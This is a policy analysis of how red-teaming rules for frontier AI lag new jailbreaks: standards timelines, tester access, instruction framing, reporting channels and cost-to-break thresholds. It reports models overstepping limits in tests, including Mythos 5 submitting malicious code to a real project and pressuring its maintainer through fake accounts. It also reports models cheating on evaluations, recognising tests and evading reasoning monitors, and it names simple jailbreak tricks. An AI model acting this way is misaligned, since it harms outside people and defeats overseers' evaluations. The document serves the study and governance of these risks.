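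Under the chapter, a company also may not delay publication of an outside evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days (about six weeks) unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because disclosure would materially increase the risk. A working universal jailbreak for biological weapons would probably qualify for a longer delay, so other developers might have to learn of the most dangerous attacks through private channels.

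The Code changes more slowly than the documents that companies write under it. The European Commission says the AI Office will review it at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. The Safety and Security chapter took nine months to draft. The experts who led the drafting suggested that later reviews could be less thorough, and that the Commission should be able to make emergency updates with immediate effect in very rare cases.

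American state laws leave most of the updating to developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists a duty to update the safety framework regularly among the measures that recur in American and international rules. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. A developer whose framework promised to test against a collection of old jailbreak prompts could review it, decide that it needed no changes and still comply with the law.

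### European harmonised standards

Harmonised standards begin with a formal request from the European Commission. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, drafts them, and national members and other interested parties comment. After a standard is published, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of compliance then takes effect. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this moves the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that a company does not comply.

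The Commission asked the standards bodies to write standards for the AI Act in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, robustness and cybersecurity, all for "high-risk" AI systems such as those used in hiring or policing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed their first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025.

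In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to speed up standards development, with a target of the last quarter of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts and allowed the committee to skip the final vote on a standard if the public consultation went well.

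The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management. The standards bodies adopted it on July 12, 2026, and it took legal effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. That was 41 months after the request and 18 months after the first deadline. The rest were still in development in October. A fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 35 of the committee's standards as under development, including the one on risk management.

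CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the new standard as a guide to setting up and maintaining a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to organise and check its own work. Following the standard would not necessarily teach a company how to attack a model.

The delay also led the European Union to postpone its main rules for high-risk systems. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, when none of the standards meant to explain them had legal effect. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. It also postponed the rules for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices by 12 months, to August 2, 2028. In the preamble, the European Union named the late standards as one reason companies faced a heavier burden than expected. Parliament approved the change on June 16, according to the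 Council of the European Union (2026), and the Council followed on June 29. The new law came into force on July 27, six days before the old deadline.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly give the EU more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that extra months do not fix this. Article 55 is a more useful comparison for red-teaming. The EU began enforcing it on schedule in August 2026 without a harmonised standard, because developers could rely on the Code or show compliance in another way. If legislators make a testing duty wait for a standard, any delay to the standard will also delay the duty.

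A harmonised standard for red-teaming frontier models is a long way off. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards "without undue delay", but only for high-risk systems and the related product laws. If the Commission requested a red-teaming standard in January 2027 and the work took 41 months again, the standard would take effect in June 2030. The drafters might go faster because they could start from the Code, but 41 months is how long the fastest standard in the first request took.

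### International standards, China and statutes

European standards bodies can adopt an international standard in full, which could save them some drafting, but ISO and IEC are still preparing their specification on red-teaming. Once they publish it, their procedures call for a review within three years, or within five if they turn it into a full international standard. Even a published standard may not fit the AI Act. The European Commission considers the 2023 ISO and IEC standard on AI management unsuitable for the Act's rules on quality management, because its goals and definitions differ from the Act's.

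China's national standard sets rules for test questions but leaves their wording to whoever builds the question bank. The standard came into force about 20 months after the technical document it builds on, but an assessor could add a new jailbreak to the bank the day after hearing of it, though the standard does not require this.

Statutes take the longest to change. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the EU published it in July 2024, and after the Digital Omnibus the last of its main rules will apply from August 2028. Article 112 requires a general evaluation by August 2, 2029, and every four years after that. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect about 18 months later, in January 2027. California's SB 53 took effect faster, a little over three months after the governor signed it. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend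 each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". Updated definitions could keep the right companies within the law, but they would not directly change how those companies test.

### How many attack families a list would miss

Suppose the booksellers' association publishes a list of tricks that every shop's chatbot must withstand. It issues a new edition every two years and stops accepting entries a year before each edition, to leave time for drafting and comments. A trick invented the day before entries close appears on the list a year later, while one invented the day after misses that edition and appears three years later, so the average delay is two years.

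In general, if the drafters stop adding attacks D years before publication and publish a new edition every R years, the average wait is D + R/2. If r new attack families appear each year, the average number missing from the current edition is:

r × (D + R/2)

If four new families of attack appear each year, drafting takes one year and a new edition comes out every two years, each edition is missing 4 families on the day it is published and 12 just before it is replaced. The average is 4 × (1 + 1) = 8.

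| Drafting period (D) | Time between editions (R) | Average wait | Average families missing, if r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 years | 3.5 years | 14 |
| 1 year | 2 years | 2 years | 8 |
| 6 months | 1 year | 1 year | 4 |
| 1 month | 1 month | 6 to 7 weeks | 0.5 |

These inputs are illustrative, though a one-year drafting period is realistic. In October 2025 CEN-CENELEC expected to begin public consultation on the quality management standard within weeks, and the standard took legal effect nearly a year later. Drafters can change a text after consultation, but adding a new attack family might require them to consult again.

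Under this formula, a standards body should focus on shortening the drafting period. Cutting a year from drafting reduces the average number of missing attack families by four, whereas cutting a year from the interval between editions reduces it by only two. A body that published every year but still took a year to draft each edition would miss six families on average.

The rate r is the weakest input because it depends on what counts as one attack. Grouping the twelve families in *Beyond AUROC* by mechanism leaves about eight. If r fell in the same proportion, from 4 to about 2.7, the average number missing would fall from 8 to about 5.3 without any change in what attackers could do. Counting individual jailbreak prompts would raise r into the thousands, and counting underlying weaknesses might lower it to less than one a year.

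The formula also treats all families as equally important, although one missing family that works on every leading model matters more than seven that work on none. And it assumes that new families appear at a steady rate, but r could rise sharply during the life of a single edition if developers or attackers use AI to search for new techniques.

### Parts of a rule that age slowly

Much of a testing rule does not need to change when attacks do. A duty to keep records of red-teaming remains useful when new jailbreaks appear, as do rules on who may test, how much access testers get, which harms they must look for and how quickly the developer must report a serious incident. For example, signatories of the Code have between two and fifteen days to file an initial incident report, depending on the harm, and those deadlines do not need revising because of a new jailbreak technique.

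A testing law can be useful even though legislation is slow to change, but this is harder to argue for a rule that contains a list of attacks or a pass mark based on one. The list determines what the test measures, so once the list is out of date, the rule's other duties only ensure that the developer properly carries out and documents the wrong test.

For keeping tests current with new attacks, having no harmonised standard is better than having one that lists specific attacks and rarely changes. A developer that passed every attack on a three-year-old list would be presumed to comply, and the AI Office would have to prove otherwise. Without the standard, the developer would have to persuade the office that its methods were up to date.

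### What faster revision costs

Developers need to know what a test will require before they run it. If a regulator updates its list on the first of every month and a developer needs six weeks to test a model, the list will change at least once before the developer finishes. A developer that must always satisfy the latest version may never be able to release the model. The obvious remedy is to apply the list that was in force when testing began, although this adds up to six weeks to the lag. The Code's drafters also wanted the rules to be more predictable for developers, so they recommended updates on a regular cycle, such as every two years.

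Speed also reduces the time for consultation. Under the emergency measures of October 2025, a standards committee that skips the final vote leaves comments from the public consultation for the next version. A standard could therefore take effect with a serious gap that a researcher had already pointed out. CEN-CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and kept both the consultation and a final round of comments from the committee's working groups. Concern about openness has continued nonetheless. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a November request to the Commission about the bodies that write these standards.

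Consultation is valuable for deciding who must test, what counts as harm and how strict the pass mark should be, because people with different interests bear the resulting costs and risks. It is less suitable for choosing the attacks. If a regulator published a draft list of working jailbreaks for three months of comment, criminals could use them and developers could prepare their models for those specific attacks. Small expert groups can reasonably choose test attacks in private, as long as outsiders can check their work later.

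### Powers to change rules without a new law

Legislators can let officials update technical details. The European Commission may change some parts of the AI Act through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission says it can use delegated acts to change, for example, the list of high-risk uses, which it must review every year, and the computing threshold above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

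The Commission can amend Annex XI by delegated act, but not the testing duty in Article 55. Annex XI sets out the technical documentation that developers must keep, including a description of their adversarial testing. The Commission could probably use this power to make developers record which attack families they tried and when they last updated their tests. This would make outdated tests much easier for the AI Office to find, though it would not require developers to improve them.

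The Commission used a related power for the first harmonised standard, EN 18286. It gave the standard legal effect through an implementing decision, without a vote in Parliament, 94 days after the standards bodies adopted the text. That was about 7% of the 41 months since the request. Even if the Commission had acted on the day of adoption, the standard would still have taken more than three years, so faster legal powers help most when the technical content is already ready.

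Guidance avoids most of these steps. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code says that the AI Office may issue guidance between reviews to clarify the Code's concepts. Article 55 already requires testing that reflects the state of the art, so the office could announce that state-of-the-art testing now includes a newly discovered family of jailbreaks. A developer that ignored the announcement would struggle to argue that its tests were current, even though the announcement would not create a new duty.

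The Code contains an even more direct channel. When signatories list possible risks, they must take into account relevant information that the AI Office sends them or publishes, and information from bodies the office endorses for this purpose, such as the international network of AI safety institutes. If the UK institute found a new attack on Monday, the AI Office could in principle warn every signatory by the end of the week, provided it had staff who follow the subject closely. In July 2025 the Code's drafters warned that nobody at the office had the job of watching developments at the frontier, and asked the Commission to set up a unit to do it.

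## Who does the testing, with what access and instructions

Testers who know the latest attacks can still reach opposite results on the same system. For example, expert red-teamers broke an Anthropic classifier system that had withstood a large paid testing programme. A law that requires adversarial testing therefore leaves much of the outcome to whoever chooses the testers, the version of the model they get and their instructions.

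### Four kinds of tester

In the bookshop example, the owner knows exactly how the chatbot's filter works but wants to open on Monday. A hired tester has no stake in the opening date but wants to be hired again next year. Customers see only the chat window, but they lose nothing by embarrassing the shop and can keep trying to get past the filter for as long as the shop stays open. The table compares the access and incentives of typical testers of frontier models.

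| Tester | Independence | Skill | Usual access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Lowest, because their employer wants to release the model | Know the safeguards best | Everything | All of development, up to the launch date |
| Outside evaluators | Greater, but the developer controls access and sometimes approves the report | Often specialists, for example in virology | Finished product, sometimes a version without safeguards | Often a few weeks |
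| Government institutes | No commercial stake, but open to political pressure | Strong on hacking and weapons | Much the same as outside evaluators | Up to 30 days under the US order |
| The public | High, unless they sign a confidentiality agreement | Mostly low, with a few exceptional people | Finished product only | As long as the model is available |

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public summary. The approved summary still reported that METR had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating included extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI asked for changes to the summary.

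The EU's Code of Practice normally requires independent evaluators but makes an exception for companies that can't find a qualified one. That exception could matter a lot, because few organisations can test whether a frontier model would help someone make a biological weapon. The Code also usually limits how long a company can delay an outsider's findings to 30 business days, so a signatory with a right of approval like OpenAI's could postpone an embarrassing result but should not be able to suppress it.

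Government testers are financially independent of developers but still depend on politicians. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that CAISI, the US testing centre, lost its director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, after White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. Burns had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Many of the people who know the current attacks best have worked for a developer, so a strict rule against such ties would exclude them.

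The US review of hacking abilities has a different weakness. The director of the NSA both sets and applies the standard, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres take no money from AI developers and already have secure facilities. But they work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

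### Access with and without safeguards

Testers may get the finished product, a version with some or all of its safeguards turned off, or a view of the model's internals, such as the raw reasoning it writes before it answers. A test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in autumn 2026 shows how much the type of access can matter.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before release. One test asked the model to help evade the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version with the full safeguards refused every request. When OpenAI turned off the biology classifiers, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests, although earlier pre-release models had refused all of them under the same conditions. In some cases the model replaced the dangerous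 sequence with a harmless one and then helped, which lowers the immediate risk but still teaches the user a method.

A tester with access only to the finished product would have recorded a perfect score and missed the problem. The model itself had almost stopped refusing these requests, so anyone who got past the classifiers would have met little further resistance. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

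The testing schedule was tight. SecureBio got access on October 26, reported preliminary findings on October 30 and received the updated versions on November 6. It delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public launch. If it had found the weakness in the last week instead of the first, OpenAI would have had to choose between a hurried repair and a late release. A rule on testing time should therefore allow for a repair and a second test.

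A regulator who wants to know both how dangerous a model is and how well its developer has protected it needs tests with safeguards off and tests with them on. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) turned off the hacking safeguards for tests it published in December. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use.

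Government testers have also found weaknesses that developers then fixed. According to SecureWorld, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, some of them on models with reduced safeguards. Its testers got past Anthropic's safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by substituting characters in the text, and Anthropic patched both weaknesses. Both tricks are simple, which suggests that a second testing team can help even a developer with a strong team of its own. The UK institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 took more skill, and OpenAI reproduced and blocked them before release.

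### Instructions to red-teamers

Two teams with equal skill and access may still test different things if their instructions differ. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some told testers little more than to make the AI behave badly, while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each. Exercises lasted from half an hour to two weeks.

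The researchers then ran an experiment in which only the instructions changed. They took five real sets of instructions, including one from Anthropic and one from the UK institute, and had an AI model rewrite each for three kinds of harm: physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy. They also varied how precisely the instructions named the harm, using three levels. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the next specified "loss of life", and the narrowest added step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin. This produced 45 sets of instructions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five open-weight models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Another AI model judged the answers.

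| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / at middle level / narrowly | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without examples / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without definitions of harm / with definitions | 18.7% / 15.1% |

These differences are real but moderate. Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change in the kind of harm named multiplies the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change in the model under attack by about 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The kind of harm therefore mattered nearly as much as the choice of model, but all the factors in their statistical model together explained only about 10% of the variation in whether attacks succeeded.

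The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the table suggests. Both came with the original five documents, which also differed in other ways, so any of those differences could have caused the effect. The experiment also used an AI attacker, but the instructions were originally for people, who might respond differently. Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a frontier model, first as attacker and then as target, and found the same patterns.

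The results for narrow wording matter most for a testing law. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only 5.3% of the time when they named a specific deadly harm such as making ricin. A law that told testers to look only for ricin recipes would make this model look better than one that told them to look for physical harm. The model's safeguards are probably stronger on that subject, so the lower figure isn't misleading in itself, and a 5.3% chance of getting a ricin recipe may be worse than a 13.9% chance of getting something milder. A rule could require testers to try both the broad subject and the worst specific cases, and report the results separately.

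Feffer and colleagues also argue that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that nobody asked testers to look for. This rests more on logic than on their experiment, which mainly measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many other harms the attacker overlooked. It is still a good reason to give testers some time without a list of harms to look for, as the Code of Practice does. Feffer and colleagues recommend disclosing the testers' instructions with the results, or at least describing them when the full text could help attackers. A regulator comparing two attack success rates would need to know, for example, whether only one team had received worked examples.

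### The UK institute's test incident

Giving skilled testers a model without safeguards can also endanger people outside the test. In late July 2026 the UK institute tested seven models in 122 runs of a hacking exercise, in which the model had to find protected data in a simulated network. The institute had turned off the developers' hacking classifiers and allowed open internet access, both common practice at the time. In 10 of the runs the models took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was with GPT-5.6 Sol.

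In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute had never told the models to leave outsiders alone, and errors in some of its prompts implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution. It also did not monitor the exercise live. The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, and staff discovered it on July 28, when a general security system detected traffic through the anonymity network Tor. They stopped all the runs within an hour.

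Private testers have made similar mistakes. Anthropic disclosed three attacks on outside organisations in July and found a fourth in August, which its first search for such cases, through about 141,000 transcripts, had missed. All four happened during exercises built by the same outside partner, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

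The UK institute has since introduced tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. A law that required more testing of unprotected models would also need to require such precautions from both government and private testers.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognizes a test may follow the rules only until the test ends, so testers may learn little about how it treats ordinary users.

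Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this problem for the UK institute after the incident. They built 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Among newer Anthropic models, the rate was 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. The older GPT-5.5 also scored zero, but its reasoning for holding back was mostly about practical obstacles, so it might have tried if the opportunity had been easier.

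A model's beliefs about the exercise can distort such results. If it believes the outside world in the exercise is simulated, it may attack more freely than it would in reality, so the test overstates the danger. The test can also understate the danger, because a model may hold back if it believes its own conduct is being tested. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% result is hard to interpret.

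For the newer Anthropic models, the main worry is that test results may understate how badly the models would behave outside a test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, while its successors did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the successors had better values or were better at recognising the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about how much of the improvement is due to better training. The 2% figure is also an imperfect measure of what Mythos 5 could recognise, because when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of conduct.

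Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays from OpenAI's November safety document that the company's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Testers detect evaluation awareness largely by reading that reasoning, so they may increasingly fail to notice it. Mowshowitz expects future Astra models to always recognize tests unless OpenAI changes course. Two models are limited evidence for that prediction, though the UK institute saw simulation awareness rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra.

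A model's answers about what it would do don't reliably predict what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the original incident in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it attacked in every sample when they let it continue the task. Even after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to its notes, it attacked in three of 25 samples. The model could have scored well on a static test made of questions about right and wrong.

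The researchers advise evaluators to take misconduct seriously even when a model's output describes its surroundings as simulated. In the real incident, Mythos 5's output had described real people as simulated. Another response is to study models outside formal tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and in use, which gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested.

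All of this weakens tests of a model's own conduct, such as whether it deceives people or breaks rules to finish a task. It may also weaken capability tests, because a model could deliberately do badly. It weakens red-teaming of safeguards much less, because if a tester extracts working instructions for a weapon, the safeguards have failed whether or not the model suspected a test. A clean result is slightly less reliable, since a model that recognises a red-teamer might refuse more firmly than it would refuse a criminal. But despite GPT-6.2 Astra's awareness, OpenAI still found that the model's resistance to jailbreaks had got worse in some respects, and adjusted what it refuses.

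### Where outsiders can report a jailbreak

Most jailbreaks that appear after release come from people who have no contract with the developer. In August 2026 Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, surveyed how such people could report a jailbreak and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route. Both companies paid for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a researcher had to apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and accept the company's grading under unpublished criteria. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

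Google argued that such programmes are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relied instead on the feedback buttons in its products, which let users mark an answer as unsafe but not explain how they got it. SpaceXAI gave an email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

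The confidentiality agreements also slow the spread of information. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after they are repaired, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers and findings. A researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the other companies or a government. A weakness that one company has repaired could therefore stay open in other models for months, while attackers face no such restriction on sharing it.

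After the government intervened in June, Anthropic set up a more open channel for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other companies, but Anthropic does not pay for reports. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want every developer to run a similar channel all year round, covering all dangerous subjects. They also propose a neutral clearing house, modelled on a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would grade each jailbreak, tell all affected companies at once and allow publication after a fixed period for fixes. Gleave runs an organisation that looks for jailbreaks, so he has an interest in better terms, but the programmes' published rules support much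 of the complaint.

### Legal protection for researchers

People may not use even a good reporting channel if they fear the consequences. Attempting a jailbreak usually breaks a developer's terms of use. Software companies often promise not to act against people who look for flaws in good faith, but this "safe harbour" may not cover jailbreaks if a company excludes them from its security programme. Careful researchers are the most likely to be deterred, since criminals would not ask for permission. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, received no response and left those models out of the study.

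The main objection to a legal safe harbour is that developers cannot know users' intentions. A researcher and a terrorist who both ask for a nerve-agent recipe send much the same prompts, and a broad right to test would give the terrorist an excuse when the developer suspended the account. That would weaken account bans, which are themselves a safeguard. The research can also produce the dangerous material it is supposed to prevent, and a careless researcher might leak it.

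Narrower protection would meet most of these objections. A law could shield researchers from lawsuits if they reported a jailbreak promptly, kept the dangerous details private and stopped once they had enough evidence to show that it worked. Companies could still be allowed to close the researchers' accounts. For the most dangerous subjects, the law could require researchers to register before testing, although that would exclude people who find a jailbreak by accident.

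Companies could still ignore reports from researchers who have legal protection. Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite a 2024 warning by legal scholars that developers may avoid documenting risks because the records could help prove negligence in a lawsuit. A company with that worry has a reason to leave reports unanswered. A safe harbour for researchers would therefore work better if companies also had a duty to acknowledge each report and record what they did about it, so that ignoring a report carried legal risk too.

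## Rules that do not name the attacks

A duty to record and respond to jailbreak reports covers techniques that nobody had thought of when the legislature wrote it. Lawmakers can write the rest of a testing rule the same way, by specifying how good the tests must be, what result the model must reach or how quickly the developer must fix a weakness, and leaving the choice of attacks to people who can change it within days.

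### State-of-the-art clauses

A clause that requires the best current methods, like the one in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, gets stricter without any amendment. A test that satisfied it in January may fall short in June if researchers have published a better one by then.

Such a clause is hard to enforce because, to penalise a developer, a regulator has to show what the state of the art was on the day of the test and that the developer fell below it. The industry has not settled what the term means even in ordinary computer security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes limited agreement on best practice for protecting the systems a model might attack, and suggests companies may need to agree on a meaning for "state of the art". *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the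 research organisation GovAI, similarly finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective.

Companies that write their own rules often word them too vaguely to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, so an outsider could not tell whether they had kept a commitment. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the industry lower its standards together. The same could happen under a state-of-the-art clause if courts took it to mean whatever most companies do.

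In the same study, a company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A regulator could therefore presume that the best published practice at any comparable developer is the state of the art, and make a developer that does less explain why. That would turn a vague duty into a dispute about evidence. The presumption would work only for practices that companies disclose, and would work badly where even the best developers do little. For example, most of the 12 companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

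### A minimum cost to break

A law could instead require a result, for example that finding a universal jailbreak for biological weapons must cost at least $100,000. A model would no longer comply if any new technique cut that cost from $200,000 to $5,000. No law sets such a minimum yet, but FAR.AI's leaderboard estimates the cost for several models using the same method.

Verifying a high minimum is expensive. By the rule of three, a tester who spends S dollars without finding a jailbreak can be 95% confident only that the average cost of finding one is above S/3. The spending needed to verify a minimum of C dollars is therefore:

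S = 3 × C

For a $100,000 minimum, testers would have to spend about $300,000 on attacks in each field, such as chemical weapons or hacking, and every attack would have to fail. A frontier developer could afford that, but a regulator checking a dozen models several times a year would need a large budget.

How hard a model appears to attack also depends on the tester's skill. In FAR.AI's tests, an expert's attacks succeeded far more often than random ones. But Timm and colleagues found that both kinds of attack tended to succeed in largely the same areas on the two weaker models, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations of model and field. A mediocre tester may therefore identify the weak spots correctly but badly underestimate how easily a good attacker could exploit them.

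Regulators could partly correct for differences in skill between teams by having every team attack the same reference model first. If good teams break the reference model in 10 hours and a new team needs 40, the new team's failure to break another model is weak evidence that the model is secure. This correction may not work for the best-defended models, because the correlation comes from two weakly defended models and both approaches used the same building blocks.

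Errors in judging the answers can matter as much as skill. When Timm and colleagues compared their automatic judge with human reviewers, it wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of real successes and 33% of those in biology. If the judge missed successes at the average rate for biology, a biology attack that worked every time would score about 67%, too low to count as universal. A legal threshold would need a more sensitive judge or a correction for missed successes.

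Any fixed number also gives developers a reason to optimize for the measure. A developer who knew the official test was an automated search could slow such searches down, which would raise the measured cost without hindering an expert. The regulator could reduce this temptation by using several kinds of attacker and counting the lowest cost any of them achieved.

### Required safeguards

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards", based on what other developers already do. No known or easily found jailbreak from a base set may reliably get usable help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The argument is that several companies already run publicly described defences against these attacks, so a developer whose model fails could have prevented the failure with better engineering.

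The standard does not prescribe a particular filter. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of safeguards, including independent filters on both requests and answers, and monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal signals. A statute could require layers in general terms and leave the engineering to developers.

FAR.AI's standard does name attacks, though loosely. Its base set contains 67 components, 23 of which carry the harmful request. The others add a persona, a disguise for the text, a follow-up message or something similar. Software can combine the components into more than 100 million attacks, too many for a developer to block one at a time. But a developer could train against the 67 components and remain vulnerable to an attack built from something else. FAR.AI has also left for a later version of the standard attacks that adjust to a live model's answers.

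FAR.AI replies that the standard is only a minimum. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments make the standard a condition of buying AI models and use it to decide where to spend limited testing budgets. Those are good uses for a minimum. Copying version 1.0 into a statute would be riskier, because required safeguards also go out of date. A law could refer to the current version instead, but FAR.AI could then change companies' legal duties, and a private nonprofit should probably not have that power without public oversight.

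### Secret and refreshed tests

Developers cannot train a model on attacks they have never seen. Scale Labs, which runs the FORTRESS leaderboard, therefore uses private prompts as well as public ones. FAR.AI also held some attacks back from its tests.

Testing a model on both public and private prompts can reveal that its developer trained it for the test. If the model gives harmful answers to 1% of the public prompts and 9% of equally difficult private ones, the developer has probably corrected its answers to the public prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. A legal test could then use only the private score.

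However, prompts do not stay secret for long, because the developer of a hosted model receives everything that testers send, including the attacks that worked. Testers can forbid the developer to train on their traffic, or they can run the model on computers that the developer cannot observe. A simpler option is to use each attack only once, but a test with 500 attacks, run four times a year, would then require writing 2,000 attacks annually.

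A company could fairly object that it cannot contest a failed test without seeing the attacks that succeeded. The regulator would have to show it those attacks in confidence anyway, so that the company could fix the weakness. The regulator could also publish retired attacks after about a year, except any that still work, so that outsiders could check whether the tests had been current.

### Testing after release

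FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as new models appear, and a law could require developers to keep testing a model for as long as they sell it. GovAI recommends that developers report how they reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge. It also wants a separate report for each major way of offering a model, because a model's safeguards may differ between platforms.

Frequent tests produce false alarms. Suppose a model meets the standard, but each weekly test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it. The chance of at least one wrong failure in a year is:

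1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

If a penalty also required a failed independent retest, the chance would drop to 0.25% per week and about 12% per year. A single failed test should therefore lead to a closer look, not a fine.

Frequent tests can also be outdated. A developer could run last year's attacks every night and truthfully describe its testing as continuous. The rule would need to specify what share of the attacks must be new, such as a tenth each month.

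### Deadlines for repair

Another design leaves the tests fairly open and sets a deadline for repairing a weakness once somebody finds it. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this, with seven-day deadlines for reporting and responding but none for the repair itself. Deadlines are realistic for many jailbreaks, since companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, according to Gleave and Barton-Cooper. FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that its researchers found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Opus 4 and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce the risks.

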